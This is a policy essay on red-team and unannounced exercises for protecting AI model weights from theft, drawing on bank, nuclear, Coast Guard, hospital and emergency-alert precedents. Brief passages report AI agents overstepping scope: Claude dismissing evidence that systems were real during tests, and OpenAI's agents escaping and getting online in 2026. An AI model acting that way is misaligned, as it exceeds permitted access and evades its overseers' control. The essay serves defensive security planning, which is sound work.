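Banks can keep their tests secret from defenders and the NRC can't, largely because the NRC's exercises are more dangerous. The worst likely accident in a bank's test is an outage, which the control team can limit by stopping the testers. In an NRC exercise, guards with loaded rifles could shoot the mock attackers if they thought the assault was real. An AI developer's test would be closer to a bank's, since a thief would most likely take the weights over a network, though secret tests can cause harm even where nobody is armed.

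The nuclear approach to judging outcomes suits model weights better than the banking approach. Banks have many services and many kinds of loss, so their regulators reasonably avoid a single verdict. A developer protecting a particular file can define exactly what counts as losing it.

An exercise can also combine the two methods. The testers could attack in secret for some weeks, as they do at banks. If nobody notices, the control team could give the defenders a clue and time the contest from that point, as in a force-on-force exercise.

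### What developers disclose about their own tests

AI developers already hire outside attackers to some extent. OpenAI lists red teaming and penetration testing among the internal and external assessments of its security controls, along with scans for known flaws and audits against two common security standards. It does not say how often the red teams attack, which systems they may target, whether the defenders know, or what the teams have found. In version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, Anthropic said it expected its security audits to include periodic, broad tests by well-regarded independent red-teamers, but it gave no results.

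Such statements could describe anything from a week-long scan of a website to a three-month covert attack on the servers that hold the weights. A company could be more precise without helping a thief by following the model of a bank's attestation and giving the dates, the functions in scope, the number of days of active attack and whether the testers came from outside. It could also say whether the defenders knew about the test, which a DORA attestation can leave out because the rules already require secrecy.

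A developer can also adopt the bank method unchanged. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for companies that matter to the wider system and already manage their technology well, but it says companies of any type or size can use the framework, in finance or elsewhere. Under CREST's guidance on threat-led tests, a regulator's involvement is optional. But a TIBER-EU attestation needs the signature of an official who followed the test, so a developer would have to find another credible signatory.

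The bank timetable of a 9 to 12 month project every three years would miss most of what happens at an AI company, which may release several models and build a new data centre in that time. A full test every year, with shorter attacks on new systems in between, seems more sensible, though it would cost considerably more.

### A dummy weight file as the flag

Testers should use a dummy file instead of the real weights, because taking the real weights out of the building would create the kind of copy the company is trying to prevent. To test only the transfer alarms, someone can simply send the dummy file out. In a full test, the attackers must first find the file and get past its protection.

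The dummy file must be as hard to steal as the real one. It should have the same size, format, naming style, encryption and access rules, and sit in the same storage. Its contents should be random numbers rather than zeros, because a file of zeros shrinks to almost nothing when compressed and could leave the network in seconds. Some monitoring tools recognise sensitive files by their contents, so a member of the control team would have to quietly register the dummy with those tools, or the test would be unfair to the defenders.

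The idea of a target set helps define what counts as a loss. A thief gains little from an encrypted file or its key alone, so the set could consist of both. The defence would fail when the testers hold both on a machine outside the company's network. The rules should also specify how much of the file the testers must obtain for the theft to count.

Some routes, such as through the memory of a server running the model, lead to the real weights rather than a dummy. On these routes, testers can stop once they are able to take the weights, just as CBEST allows them to stop short of carrying out a destructive attack. They might prove they got that far by reading a short code the control team left on the machine.

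### Limits on touching production training

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. If a tester crashes it, the company loses the work done since the last saved copy, which is expensive but easy to notice. A tester who accidentally changes the training data could do more harm, because the run would continue and the fault might not appear until the model was finished, and its cause might never be traced.

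Banks accept some risk to live systems, and a developer can do the same for most of its network, including the storage that holds finished weights. Testers could be allowed to look at active training runs but not alter them. Once they were able to change the data or the code, they would leave a harmless marker in an agreed place, tell the control team, and continue the attack on a copy. The European Commission requires testers to prepare kill switches tied to the scope and end date of the test, and to remove their tools afterwards. Both precautions matter more where a forgotten program could end up inside a training run.

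Anthropic's 2026 security campaign left out its evaluation systems, where the trouble turned out to be. The bank rule that a company must explain each omission in writing would be useful here. An outside tester could at least have disputed an entry such as "evaluation servers: excluded because they hold nothing valuable."

### Testing for insiders

The Bank of England expects every CBEST test to consider a malicious insider. It suggests that testers use real user profiles and live devices, with help from staff where necessary, to make the simulation convincing. Otherwise the defenders might catch the tester by noticing a new account, a clue that a real insider would not give them.

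A developer could give a tester the laptop and account of a researcher who has agreed to take part. The tester would then try to obtain weights through the normal procedures, for example by asking for permission to move a model to another cluster. If the rules require a second person's approval, the test would show whether that person asks any questions. More ambitiously, the company could hire the tester as an ordinary employee. The ECB says a test may involve sending people into an organisation under a false identity, and advises a thorough legal analysis beforehand.

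Nobody should be offered a bribe in an exercise, so testers can't find out whether an employee would take one. They can only start by assuming that somebody has taken one. The exercise report should leave out the name of the colleague who approved the transfer. If ten people would have approved it, the procedure is at fault, and blaming one of them would make the others less honest in the replay.

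### AI agents as attackers

The break-ins of 2026 showed how quickly AI agents can take over parts of a real network. The Bank of England already counts automation with AI among the methods of highly capable attackers. A developer that tests itself only against attackers working at human speed may overestimate how much time its staff have to respond.

Agents would also make tests cheaper to repeat. A human team might spend three months on one attack, and the company would be reluctant to pay for another just to check a repair. Agents could attempt the same route every week, from different starting points, and show when a change to the network has reopened it. They are less useful for the parts of an attack that depend on people, such as gaining a colleague's trust in person.

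The same break-ins also show the main danger, which is that an AI agent may keep going after it reaches systems outside the test. A human tester who reaches another company's server will normally recognise the mistake and stop, but in Anthropic's tests Claude dismissed good evidence that the systems around it were real. Telling agents to stay in scope is therefore not enough, and the network should block them from everything outside the agreed systems. The control team should confirm that the block works before the test and be able to stop every agent with one command. The company should also tell the agents that they are working on live systems.

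The agents' records also need protection. An agent that finds 900 passwords will record them all in its logs, so DORA's rules on deleting captured passwords and keys after a test would have to cover those logs and any copies the model's supplier keeps. If the supplier is a competitor, the developer may prefer to use its own model. But if that model also monitors the network, it may miss the same weaknesses in both roles, so it would be wise to try at least one other model as the attacker. Experienced human testers should still plan the attack, watch the agents and decide when they have captured a flag.

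## Exercises without notice: method, evidence and dangers

Banks hide a simulated attack from their defenders for months, while nuclear plants tell their guards the date and hide only the plan of attack. An AI developer has to decide for itself how much to withhold. The less its staff know, the closer the exercise is to normal conditions, but the more likely someone is to act as though it were real. In 2018, for example, a drill that began with a few minutes' notice led to a false missile warning on phones across Hawaii.

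### Degrees of notice

| | Staff know the date and scenario | Staff know only a window | Only the control team knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff hear beforehand | "Theft of weights, Tuesday at 10" | "One exercise before July, at any hour" | Nothing |
| What the exercise tests | Whether the plan works with the right people present | Also who answers at night, and whether a deputy can decide | Also whether anyone notices an attack that nobody mentioned |
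| How staff can distort the result | Change the rota, reread the plan, prepare answers | Stay alert for months | Hardly at all, unless the secret leaks |
| Main danger | A flattering result | Staff dismiss a real alert as the exercise | Real shutdowns, calls to the police, frightened people |

A company can keep the date of an exercise secret but disclose the scenario, or the reverse. For example, it might announce that the next exercise will be about stolen weights but not say when it will happen, which would still test whether the phone list works.

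An exercise on a known date is the right place to start. A company that has never rehearsed would mainly learn from a surprise exercise that nobody knows what to do, which it could have learned from a scheduled tabletop discussion.

### The hours that daytime exercises miss

Someone could steal a file at any hour, but a company that holds all its exercises during a 40-hour working week leaves the other 128 hours, about 76 percent of the week, untested. Fewer people are watching during those hours, and the executive who can approve a shutdown is probably asleep. All three alerts that OpenAI received about its escaped agents in June and July 2026 came on weekends.

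The simplest remedy is for the control team to draw the hour at random from the whole week. Each exercise then has a 76 percent chance of falling outside office hours, and the chance that four in a row all fall inside them is about 0.3 percent. A random draw also stops the planners from choosing a convenient hour, which they are tempted to do because they have to be awake for the exercise too.

Randomly timed exercises are likely to miss short periods of weakness, such as shift handovers. Two half-hour handovers a day add up to seven hours a week, about 4 percent of the total. To learn what happens to an alert that arrives as one engineer logs off and another logs on, a planner has to schedule an exercise during a handover and supervise it more closely than usual.

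If ten engineers take turns being on call for a week, a yearly full exercise will reach each of them only about once a decade. Short phone tests fill part of the gap. The *2016.1 PREP Guidelines* (2018), from the US offshore drilling regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), cover oil-spill exercises in the United States. They call for an oil company to test every quarter whether it can reach the person authorized to hire and pay spill contractors. At least one test a year should take place outside business hours, and a test counts only if that person confirms the message. A developer could do the same with whoever may order a shutdown, who would lose a few minutes' sleep if the test came at night.

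### The Coast Guard's surprise oil spills

American companies that handle oil on or near the water must take part in surprise exercises at their own expense, unless doing so would be dangerous. The captain of the port, the Coast Guard officer in charge of a port zone, chooses a company and presents it with an imaginary spill.

The spill is small, at most 50 barrels (2,100 gallons). After it is detected, the company has one hour to put a boom, or floating barrier, in place and two hours to deploy skimmers, which lift oil off the water, and tanks to hold what they collect. A company gets no credit for bringing the equipment to the site without deploying it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026). The exercise should take no more than four hours, though it continues past that if safety or the company's real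 work delays it.

To pass, the company has to notify the right people and deploy the equipment properly. Evaluators can allow some extra time, because the deadlines are planning assumptions and conditions vary from site to site. Under BSEE's guidelines, evaluators can't decide the result on timing alone. The Coast Guard normally sends the company the result by letter within ten business days.

A company that passes is exempt from further exercises of this kind for at least 36 months. One that fails may have to go through another unannounced exercise, rewrite its response plan or pay a penalty. The exemption is a sensible reward, since each exercise costs the company money, but it also removes the surprise. A terminal operator that passes in March 2026 knows that the Coast Guard won't test it again before March 2029. This matters less because most companies must also hold their own unannounced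 exercise every year. They can count a real spill as that exercise if they evaluated their response and met the objectives. AI developers with real incidents to review could copy this provision.

The Coast Guard may hold at most four of these exercises a year in each port zone. Its quotas for 2026 add up to about 140 exercises across 41 zones. At four a year, it can test all the companies in a zone with 12 eligible companies in three years, the same length as the exemption. In zones with more companies, it chooses which to test by risk. State programmes vary. According to the Oil Spill Task Force's *2025 Drills High Level Summary Table* (2026), Alaska holds its own unannounced drills sparingly, and may require more exercises or changes to the plan if a company does badly.

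The U.S. Coast Guard (2024) described one such exercise in Guam, where its staff tested the fuel company Supreme Petroleum on May 1 and found the response satisfactory. The Coast Guard reports the number of exercises to its parent department as a measure of its own performance, but its yearly instructions give no national pass rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from those instructions whether unannounced exercises have made oil companies respond faster.

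The programme also does not test spills at two companies at once. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017) forbade Coast Guard units from holding simultaneous exercises to strain a single clean-up contractor, because the programme tests only the response to a small, likely spill. Exercises for AI developers may have the same gap. Several developers could depend on the same cloud provider or forensic firm, and a thief who attacked them all in one weekend could leave that firm short of staff, a problem that only a joint exercise would reveal.

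The most useful part of the Coast Guard precedent for an AI developer is probably the small size of the spill. Because the Coast Guard rehearses a likely accident rather than the worst one, it can start the exercise on any day and finish it in an afternoon. A developer could similarly limit its unannounced exercises to one alert, one decision and an hour or two, and announce the date of the three-day ransom scenario in advance.

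### What surprise reveals

BSEE ran 28 unannounced exercises for offshore operators in 2018 and 2019. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) reports that some response team members let the emergency call go to voicemail because they didn't recognise the number and assumed it was spam. They would almost certainly have answered if they had known the date of the exercise. On-call staff at AI companies also get many unwanted calls, and saving the number in everyone's phone would fix the problem and cost nothing.

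The same exercises also revealed faults that an announced exercise could have found. Some operators struggled to find accurate records for older wells. During a simulated power cut, one operator could not use its underwater robot to work the equipment that seals a well. A few weeks' warning would not necessarily have led anyone to check the records or the robot's power supply.

This suggests that surprise adds most where notice would give staff enough time to hide or repair a fault. Staff can change who is on shift within a day, but they cannot redesign a network that quickly. Two studies of hospital inspections are consistent with this, although they seem at first to contradict each other.

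In a nationwide Danish trial, Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to inspections, twelve without notice and eleven on a known date. Trained inspectors checked the hospitals against 113 indicators drawn from the national quality standards. The unannounced inspections found slightly fewer failures, by 0.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.5 points fewer to 1.3 points more), whereas they should have found more if hospitals had prepared specially for announced inspections. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from surprise unlikely, at least for inspections of this type. The Australian research protocol *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* notes that the trial did not examine whether unannounced inspections change a hospital's safety culture.

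The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has inspected them without notice since 2006. In 2017 Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena published a study in JAMA Internal Medicine of deaths among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared about 245,000 patients admitted during an inspection week with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of the first group had died, against 7.21 percent of the second. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death in every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 percent for patients admitted during inspections and 6.41 percent for the others.

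The overall effect is small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. But the hospitals could not choose the week, so admitting healthier patients is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

The results differ because the researchers asked different questions. The Danish researchers compared inspections with and without notice, and looked for failures to meet written standards. A few weeks' notice would probably not be enough to fix many of these failures, such as those in records and routines. The American researchers compared weeks with unannounced inspections to weeks without inspections, so they measured the effect of being watched. Staff seem to have taken more care while they knew inspectors were in the building, although the researchers could not identify what staff did differently.

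Hospitals with better inspection scores do not always have lower death rates. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, describes some studies in which patients died less often at hospitals that complied better with accreditation standards, and others that found no such link.

The Danish trial suggests that an AI developer can announce a check of its written plans, contact lists and logs without losing much. The American study points to a problem with live exercises, which is that an engineer who realises someone is watching may become more careful, even if the exercise began as a surprise. The beginning is therefore the most informative part, and the evaluator should stay out of sight until the staff have made their first decisions. The evaluator can read the chat channels and call records instead of watching in person.

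### Leaks at the Y-12 nuclear site

Staff can also get advance notice that the organizers did not intend to give. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four, but they won all four, which made the site's federal manager suspicious.

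The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed the suspicion. The day before the test, two of the participating guards had watched the computer simulations of all four scenarios. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The investigators also watched the simulations and found that certain early events revealed which attack was under way. They concluded that the department should not rely on the results of the test, which had cost tens of thousands of dollars. The case does not show how much the leak helped the guards, since the simulations may have been wrong about the two defeats.

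The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. By their account, managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target. Guards followed the mock attackers on their tour of the site, parked trucks where they would make good cover, and kept six or seven extra armed colleagues on standby. Some disabled the sensors that registered hits by smearing them with mud or Vaseline or removing the batteries. The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees whom others accused of leaking information denied doing so.

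The guards' employer had helped to plan the tests in detail, so secret information could easily reach the guards. At an AI company, a scenario could leak through a shared calendar, an invoice from the red team or a chat channel whose name reveals the exercise. If a result is far better than the company's earlier ones, the control team should look for a leak.

One remedy at Y-12 was to take a "snapshot" of where the guards were at a given moment and start the exercise with everyone in those positions. A developer can do the same with its rota. The control team saves a copy before telling anyone else about the exercise, and later compares it with the list of people who were actually on duty. Someone should ask about suspicious changes, such as the company's best engineer swapping into the Sunday shift on Friday afternoon.

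Insiders who see test material in advance need to be told to keep it secret. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at Y-12, which began with an encrypted email to these insiders, known as "trusted agents". The email did not tell them to keep the material to themselves. Managers passed along a written test, with its answers, until it reached the officers who were due to take it. The department's inspectors afterwards began using emails that recipients could not forward, and checked some material in person.

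### Three exercises that caused harm

On January 13, 2018, a supervisor finishing the night shift at Hawaii's emergency management agency decided to run a missile drill on the day shift as it started work. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that the supervisor began the drill by playing a recorded script. The recording included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". According to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, published by the public-safety communications council NPSTC, one officer heard only the second phrase. At 8:07 a.m. the officer sent a live alert warning the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. Colleagues who had heard the same recording understood that it was an exercise.

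Several faults combined to cause the false alert. The drill's script contradicted itself. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* describes a misunderstanding between the two shifts' supervisors, which left the drill without enough supervision, and notes that one person could send a missile alert without a second person's confirmation. The lack of notice made these faults more dangerous, because an officer who knew about the drill could have misheard the recording without causing harm. When federal investigators presented their first findings, the officer had refused to speak to them, so the account of what the officer heard comes from a written statement.

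The agency was also unprepared to correct the mistake. The FCC, the US communications regulator, says in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that the first official denial on social media came 13 minutes after the alert and the formal correction came after 38 minutes. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of later warnings. If an AI developer wrongly told its customers that model weights had been stolen, its next warning would also be less credible.

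The drill at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, frightened people who had no part in the response. On December 21, 2022, someone at the front desk announced over the speakers that two armed men were in the building and had fired shots. ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024) reports that the hospital had not told the patients, most of the staff or the four police agencies that answered their emergency calls. Dozens of heavily armed officers arrived, which convinced people inside that the gunmen were real.

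Two employees played the intruders in an unannounced active shooter drill at a Michigan psychiatric hospital for children. Police1's *Michigan to pay $13M settlement after holding active shooter drill* reports that armed officers surrounded them and that one sudden movement could have gotten somebody killed. Children and staff hid and sent messages to their families, according to Associated Press' *Michigan is paying $13M after shooter drill terrified psychiatric hospital for kids* (2024). The state agreed to pay $13 million, which Campus Safety Magazine's *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement* says went to 50 patients and 90 employees.

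The hospital's planners made two separate mistakes. First, they did not call the police beforehand, which would have prevented the armed response. Second, they frightened child patients, and calling the police would not have prevented that. The children had no emergency procedure to practise that would justify the fear, so the planners learned nothing from frightening them.

The third exercise is the closest to what an AI company might do. In August 2018, Michigan's Democratic Party hired a contractor to test whether its members would fall for a phishing attack, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving up their passwords. The contractor copied the login page for the national party's voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that two technology companies spotted the page and warned the national party's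 head of security, Bob Lord. The company hosting the page suspended the account, and the national party contacted federal law enforcement.

Lord later called it "an unauthorized test, not an attack". The state party had authorised it, but the login page imitated a system belonging to the national party, whose security staff did not know a test was coming. VICE's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves* reports that the national party locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone banking a few months before an election. The defenders did well, as Lord pointed out, and the episode showed that outside companies knew whom to warn. A properly authorised test could have produced the same evidence, and someone could have halted it before the lockout.

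### Rules for a safe surprise

Written authorization would have prevented the false alarm among the Democrats. Before a surprise exercise, someone with authority over each system involved should sign a document listing the permitted dates, systems and actions, along with the control team's telephone numbers. If the testers will use or imitate another company's system, that company must sign too. For an AI developer, this usually means the cloud provider, and it may include the firm that manages employee logins. Testers should carry a copy, and anyone who catches them should verify it by calling a number from their own company's directory, because a real intruder could forge the letter and list a false number.

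Everyone who might take part also needs to know a stop word, a phrase that ends the exercise at once. It must have only one meaning. After the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, the FCC advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in practice messages, since the phrase should be reserved for real emergencies. The company can teach the stop word during ordinary training without revealing when an exercise will happen. A thief who learned the word could use it to make defenders stop responding to a real theft, so staff should act on it only after a member of the control team confirms it by phone.

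Calls to the outside world are harder to manage. If engineers have to ask whether an alert is an exercise before they call the police, the answer reveals the exercise. If they do not ask, the police may come. One solution is to route all such calls through a duty officer every day of the year, so that engineers do the same thing in an exercise as in a real incident. In a real incident, the duty officer passes the call on. In an exercise, the duty officer belongs to the control team, plays the police or the customer, and records what the engineer said and when. Messages to the public should also need a second person's approval, as Hawaii's missile alerts now do. Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) lists a two-person rule for both tests and real warnings among the agency's first fixes.

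Nobody should have to go through a duty officer to report a threat to life, because the delay could be fatal if the threat is real. A surprise exercise should therefore never simulate such a threat. A scenario about stolen weights doesn't need an armed intruder, and a company that wants to rehearse for one can announce the date and invite the local police.

The company should limit distress in other ways as well. Only people with a role in the response should receive injects. The scenario should not threaten anyone's family or announce fictional redundancies. An engineer who believes for six hours that the company's best model is gone will be distressed even if nobody is in danger, so the control team should set a time at which it will reveal the exercise, whatever stage the response has reached. It should also give the next day off to anyone who was up all night. Under BSEE's guidelines,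 a safety violation will probably make the whole exercise unsatisfactory, even if the equipment arrived quickly, and this rule is worth copying.

Finally, a real attack may begin during the exercise. The control team needs an exact list of the accounts, machines, addresses and times that the exercise uses, and one of its members should compare every serious alert with it. If an alert doesn't match, the team should treat it as real until someone proves otherwise. It should give the stop word, tell the responders which evidence was artificial, and hand over to them. The control team also needs a couple of rested people in reserve in case of a real attack, just as a nuclear plant keeps a second group of armed guards during a mock assault.

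The evaluators should stay out of the way during such a handover. In several of BSEE's large exercises, operators mistook the evaluators for participants and lost time as a result. BSEE decided to keep the roles separate and considered giving its people vests or badges. A developer could give evaluators a separate chat channel and open it to the staff only once they know about the exercise.

### The case for partial notice

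For most live exercises, telling staff about a long window is better than telling them the date or nothing at all. The company might briefly announce that an exercise will take place in the next six months, at any hour, that it will not involve a threat to anybody's life, and that staff should treat every alert as real. It can then teach the stop word and the duty officer's role openly, and nobody can fairly complain of deception.

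The company loses little information in return, because six months contain more than 3,300 hours outside office hours and no head of security can spend all of them at a laptop. If staff do stay more alert during those months, that also makes the company safer.

Giving a short but definite warning of an exercise is much less useful for this purpose. Australia now requires hospital inspections at short notice, such as 48 hours. That is too short for a hospital to rebuild its routines, but long enough for an AI company to put its best engineer on the next two night shifts.

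If an exercise is due within a set window and has not happened by the last week, everyone knows that it is about to. The control team can avoid this by making a fresh draw each week with the same chance of an exercise, say 1 in 26. Exercises then come every six months on average, and staff cannot predict the next one from the time since the last. With these odds, there is about a 13 percent chance that a whole year will pass without an exercise, so the control team may want to set a latest date and keep it secret.

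The other risk is that an engineer will dismiss a real alert as the exercise. If the on-call team receives one serious alert a week, only about one in 27 over six months will come from the exercise, so an engineer who assumes an alert is the exercise will nearly always be wrong. Telling staff this figure should help, as should a rule that ignoring any alert, real or not, counts as a failure.

Complete secrecy is still better for a red-team attack that tests whether anyone notices an intruder. To run one, the developer needs a control team positioned to intercept alarms, as in the bank tests, and testers who know how to stop.

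## How performance is graded

In a security exercise, an evaluator can grade how long the staff took, whether they made the right decisions, and whether their messages were accurate and arrived in time. There were problems in all three areas during a July 2025 earthquake exercise at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium and radioactive waste for the US government.

According to the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the 2025 Full-scale Emergency Management Exercise* (2026), a manager took 31 minutes to declare an emergency after hearing that a falling utility pole had hit containers of radioactive waste and injured a worker. The limit was 15 minutes, but the manager first sent someone to fetch the list of the containers' contents. Another officer then declared the most serious class of emergency because the fire department had no resources left, although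 that class is for releases that could endanger people beyond the site boundary. Specialists later projected a radiation dose of 12.2 millirem at the boundary, but the person briefing the command room misunderstood the figure and reported 1.22 rem, a hundred times as much. The command room believed the wrong figure for 43 minutes. The first formal notice to outside agencies went out promptly, but only two of the next seven reached all the intended recipients.

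### Times, decisions and messages

Times are the easiest results to grade, provided the planner has defined when the clock starts and stops. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow at nuclear emergency exercises, starts the clock for an emergency centre when someone declares the emergency and stops it when the centre's staff are ready to take over. The choice of starting point can greatly change the result. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its escaped agents in July 2026 if the clock starts at its third alert, but almost eight weeks if it starts on May 26, by which time some agents had got online.

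In a weight-theft exercise, the evaluator needs five timestamps: when someone understood the alert, when a person with authority heard about it, when that person decided what to do, when the transfer stopped, and when the outsiders who needed to know received a notice. Logs and call records give most of these to the minute. The first four show where the staff lost time in stopping the transfer.

Decisions are harder to grade, because a sensible choice can turn out badly. NRC inspectors judge a decision by the information the staff had when they made it. By that standard, a team that disconnects a server on good evidence has decided well, even if the suspicious transfer turns out to be a backup. A poor decision can also turn out to be harmless. At Savannah River, the emergency director mistakenly believed the figure of 1.22 rem, which would have called for immediate advice to the public, but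 did not act on it. The two mistakes cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed both.

To grade communication, the evaluator can check whether each message arrived, whether it was on time and whether its facts were right. Another simple check, prompted by the hundredfold error, is whether the receiver repeats every number back with its unit. It also helps to record why a message was late. Savannah River staff spent about 10 minutes preparing one notice, and then an overloaded fax server delayed it by another 16 minutes, which faster writing would not have shortened.

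### Four ratings for homeland-security exercises

Under FEMA's exercise doctrine (HSEEP), the evaluator compares what the staff did with a list of critical tasks and picks one of four ratings, with no numerical score. The ratings appear in forms such as HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013).

| Rating | Did the staff achieve the objective? | How they did it |
|---|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Yes | They followed plans and laws, did not disrupt other work and created no extra danger |
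| S: performed with some challenges | Yes | As for P, but the evaluator saw ways to work better or faster |
| M: performed with major challenges | Yes | They disrupted other work, created extra danger or departed from plans and laws |
| U: unable to be performed | No | |

The scheme is quick to learn and works for any kind of exercise. It also distinguishes achieving an objective from achieving it well, so a team that stops a theft by cutting off several hospitals would get an M. But U covers everything from missing the objective by a minute to missing the alert entirely, so the evaluator's written notes matter more than the letter grade.

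A letter grade can also hide the fact that a team received help. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, if players miss an expected action, the control staff can deliver a "contingency inject" to give them another chance. This keeps the exercise going, much as a leg-up does for testers in a bank. The evaluator should still rate the action as missed and record separately what the team did after the hint.

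The doctrine's forms end with a final rating for each capability, which organisations complete in different ways. The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) has a field for a "total rating". A template from Secure Community Network (2024), which advises Jewish organisations in North America on security, has a field for the "Average of Points", but averaging works badly for a theft of model weights.

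### Classes of finding at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants rehearse a radiation emergency every two years, separately from the mock assaults on their guards. FEMA evaluates the state and local governments that would protect the public, and the NRC inspects the company that runs the plant. Neither gives an overall mark. FEMA sorts what it sees into four classes, which FEMA's *New Terms to Classify REPP Exercise-Related Observations and Issues* (2015) defines as follows:

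- A Level 1 finding is a failure of performance that could lead FEMA to conclude that the public near the plant lacks adequate protection.
- A Level 2 finding is a failure of performance that would not, by itself, harm public health and safety.
- A plan issue is a fault in the written plan or procedures, as opposed to what people did.
- A demonstrated strength is something that deserves recognition.

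A single Level 1 finding counts no matter how well the rest of the exercise went. In July 2022, FEMA gave one to Iowa and Clinton County after an exercise for the Quad Cities plant, because emergency workers did not have enough radiation meters or potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid. According to FEMA's *Closure of Level 1 Finding for Quad Cities Generating Station* (2022), the county showed by video ten weeks later that it had enough meters of one type, and the state bought 550 of another.

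The shortage of potassium iodide may have been partly a paperwork problem. FEMA's evaluators saw 600 packets at the county's emergency centre during the exercise, which matched the total on the county's revised equipment list. The state trained its staff not to use unapproved versions of plans. An AI developer could have the same problem if its evaluator grades staff against an old response plan.

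NRC inspectors also grade the plant operator's ability to find its own faults. They watch the exercise, note the weaknesses they see and keep the list to themselves until the operator has finished its own critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then compare the two lists. If the operator missed a weakness or played it down, that may count as a separate failure. The operator has good reason to be honest, because it doesn't know what the inspectors saw. The inspectors also try not to linger where someone is about to make a decision, since this would warn the staff that something is about to happen.

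The exercise is worth grading separately from the people in it, because a good result may mislead the company if the exercise was easy. A bad result from a good exercise is still useful. The Savannah River assessment praised a well-designed and challenging exercise but made five formal findings about the response. The Department of Energy (2024) similarly found that an exercise at a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico was adequate but that the responders "did not demonstrate proficiency".

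### The NRC's score over eight quarters

The NRC also keeps a running score for each plant on three emergency tasks: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public. Each occasion for one of these tasks is an "opportunity", and the operator succeeds if it acts accurately and on time.

**score = successful actions ÷ opportunities × 100, over the past eight quarters**

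Drills, exercises and real emergencies all count. The thresholds are in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

| Score | Colour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Green | The operator corrects its own faults under routine inspection |
| 70% to below 90% | White | The NRC gives the corrections extra oversight |
| Below 70% | Yellow | The NRC gets involved in the corrections |

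There is no Red band for this score, because the NRC prefers to identify the worst performance by inspection. To set the thresholds, it used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and counted an action as successful unless the inspectors had reported a problem. This gave about 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of 96 percent. The NRC took the square root of the success rate as the standard deviation, a measure of normal variation, and got 9.7 percentage points. One standard deviation below the average was 87 percent, which it rounded up to 90. Three standard deviations below was 67 percent, which it rounded up to 70.

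This is not mathematically rigorous, a possibility the NRC concedes. A plant has about 120 opportunities in eight quarters. If these were independent, the standard deviation of its score would be about 1.7 points. The 90 percent threshold is therefore quite lenient. A plant that fails twice as often as average would typically score about 93 percent and stay Green.

A large number of opportunities can also hide a completely failed drill. A full drill has eight opportunities, so a plant whose staff fail all eight but succeed in the other 112 still scores 93 percent. An operator can also raise a poor score by holding more drills. With 8 failures in 60 opportunities it scores 87 percent, but 20 further successes bring it to exactly 90. The NRC knew about both effects and came to see the second as an advantage, since extra drills make staff better at their jobs. That is reasonable for a skill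 that improves with practice, but less reassuring if the original failure would have led to the loss of the company's model weights.

The NRC also worried that an operator could meet the 90 percent threshold by coaching one small team through several rehearsals before each graded exercise. A second indicator therefore tracks the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past eight quarters. It turns White below 80 percent and Yellow below 60 percent. An AI developer could easily copy this indicator, and should count everyone who might be on call, including at night and on weekends.

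The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has proposed counting failures instead. Under its draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a plant stays Green if it misses at most one objective in eight quarters and turns Yellow if it misses two. Extra successes don't reduce this count. But an operator that holds fewer exercises has fewer chances to miss an objective, so the method needs a fixed minimum number of exercises.

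The NRC became interested in numerical indicators after its looser grades drew criticism. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the agency's executive director for operations recalls that critics saw its earlier assessments of plants as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency (King, 2026). King adds that the staff dropped a wholesale rewrite of the indicators and planned to review them one by one from January 2026. Together with changes already approved, the paper's proposals would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. With fewer inspectors on site, the NRC would rely more on scores that operators largely calculate themselves.

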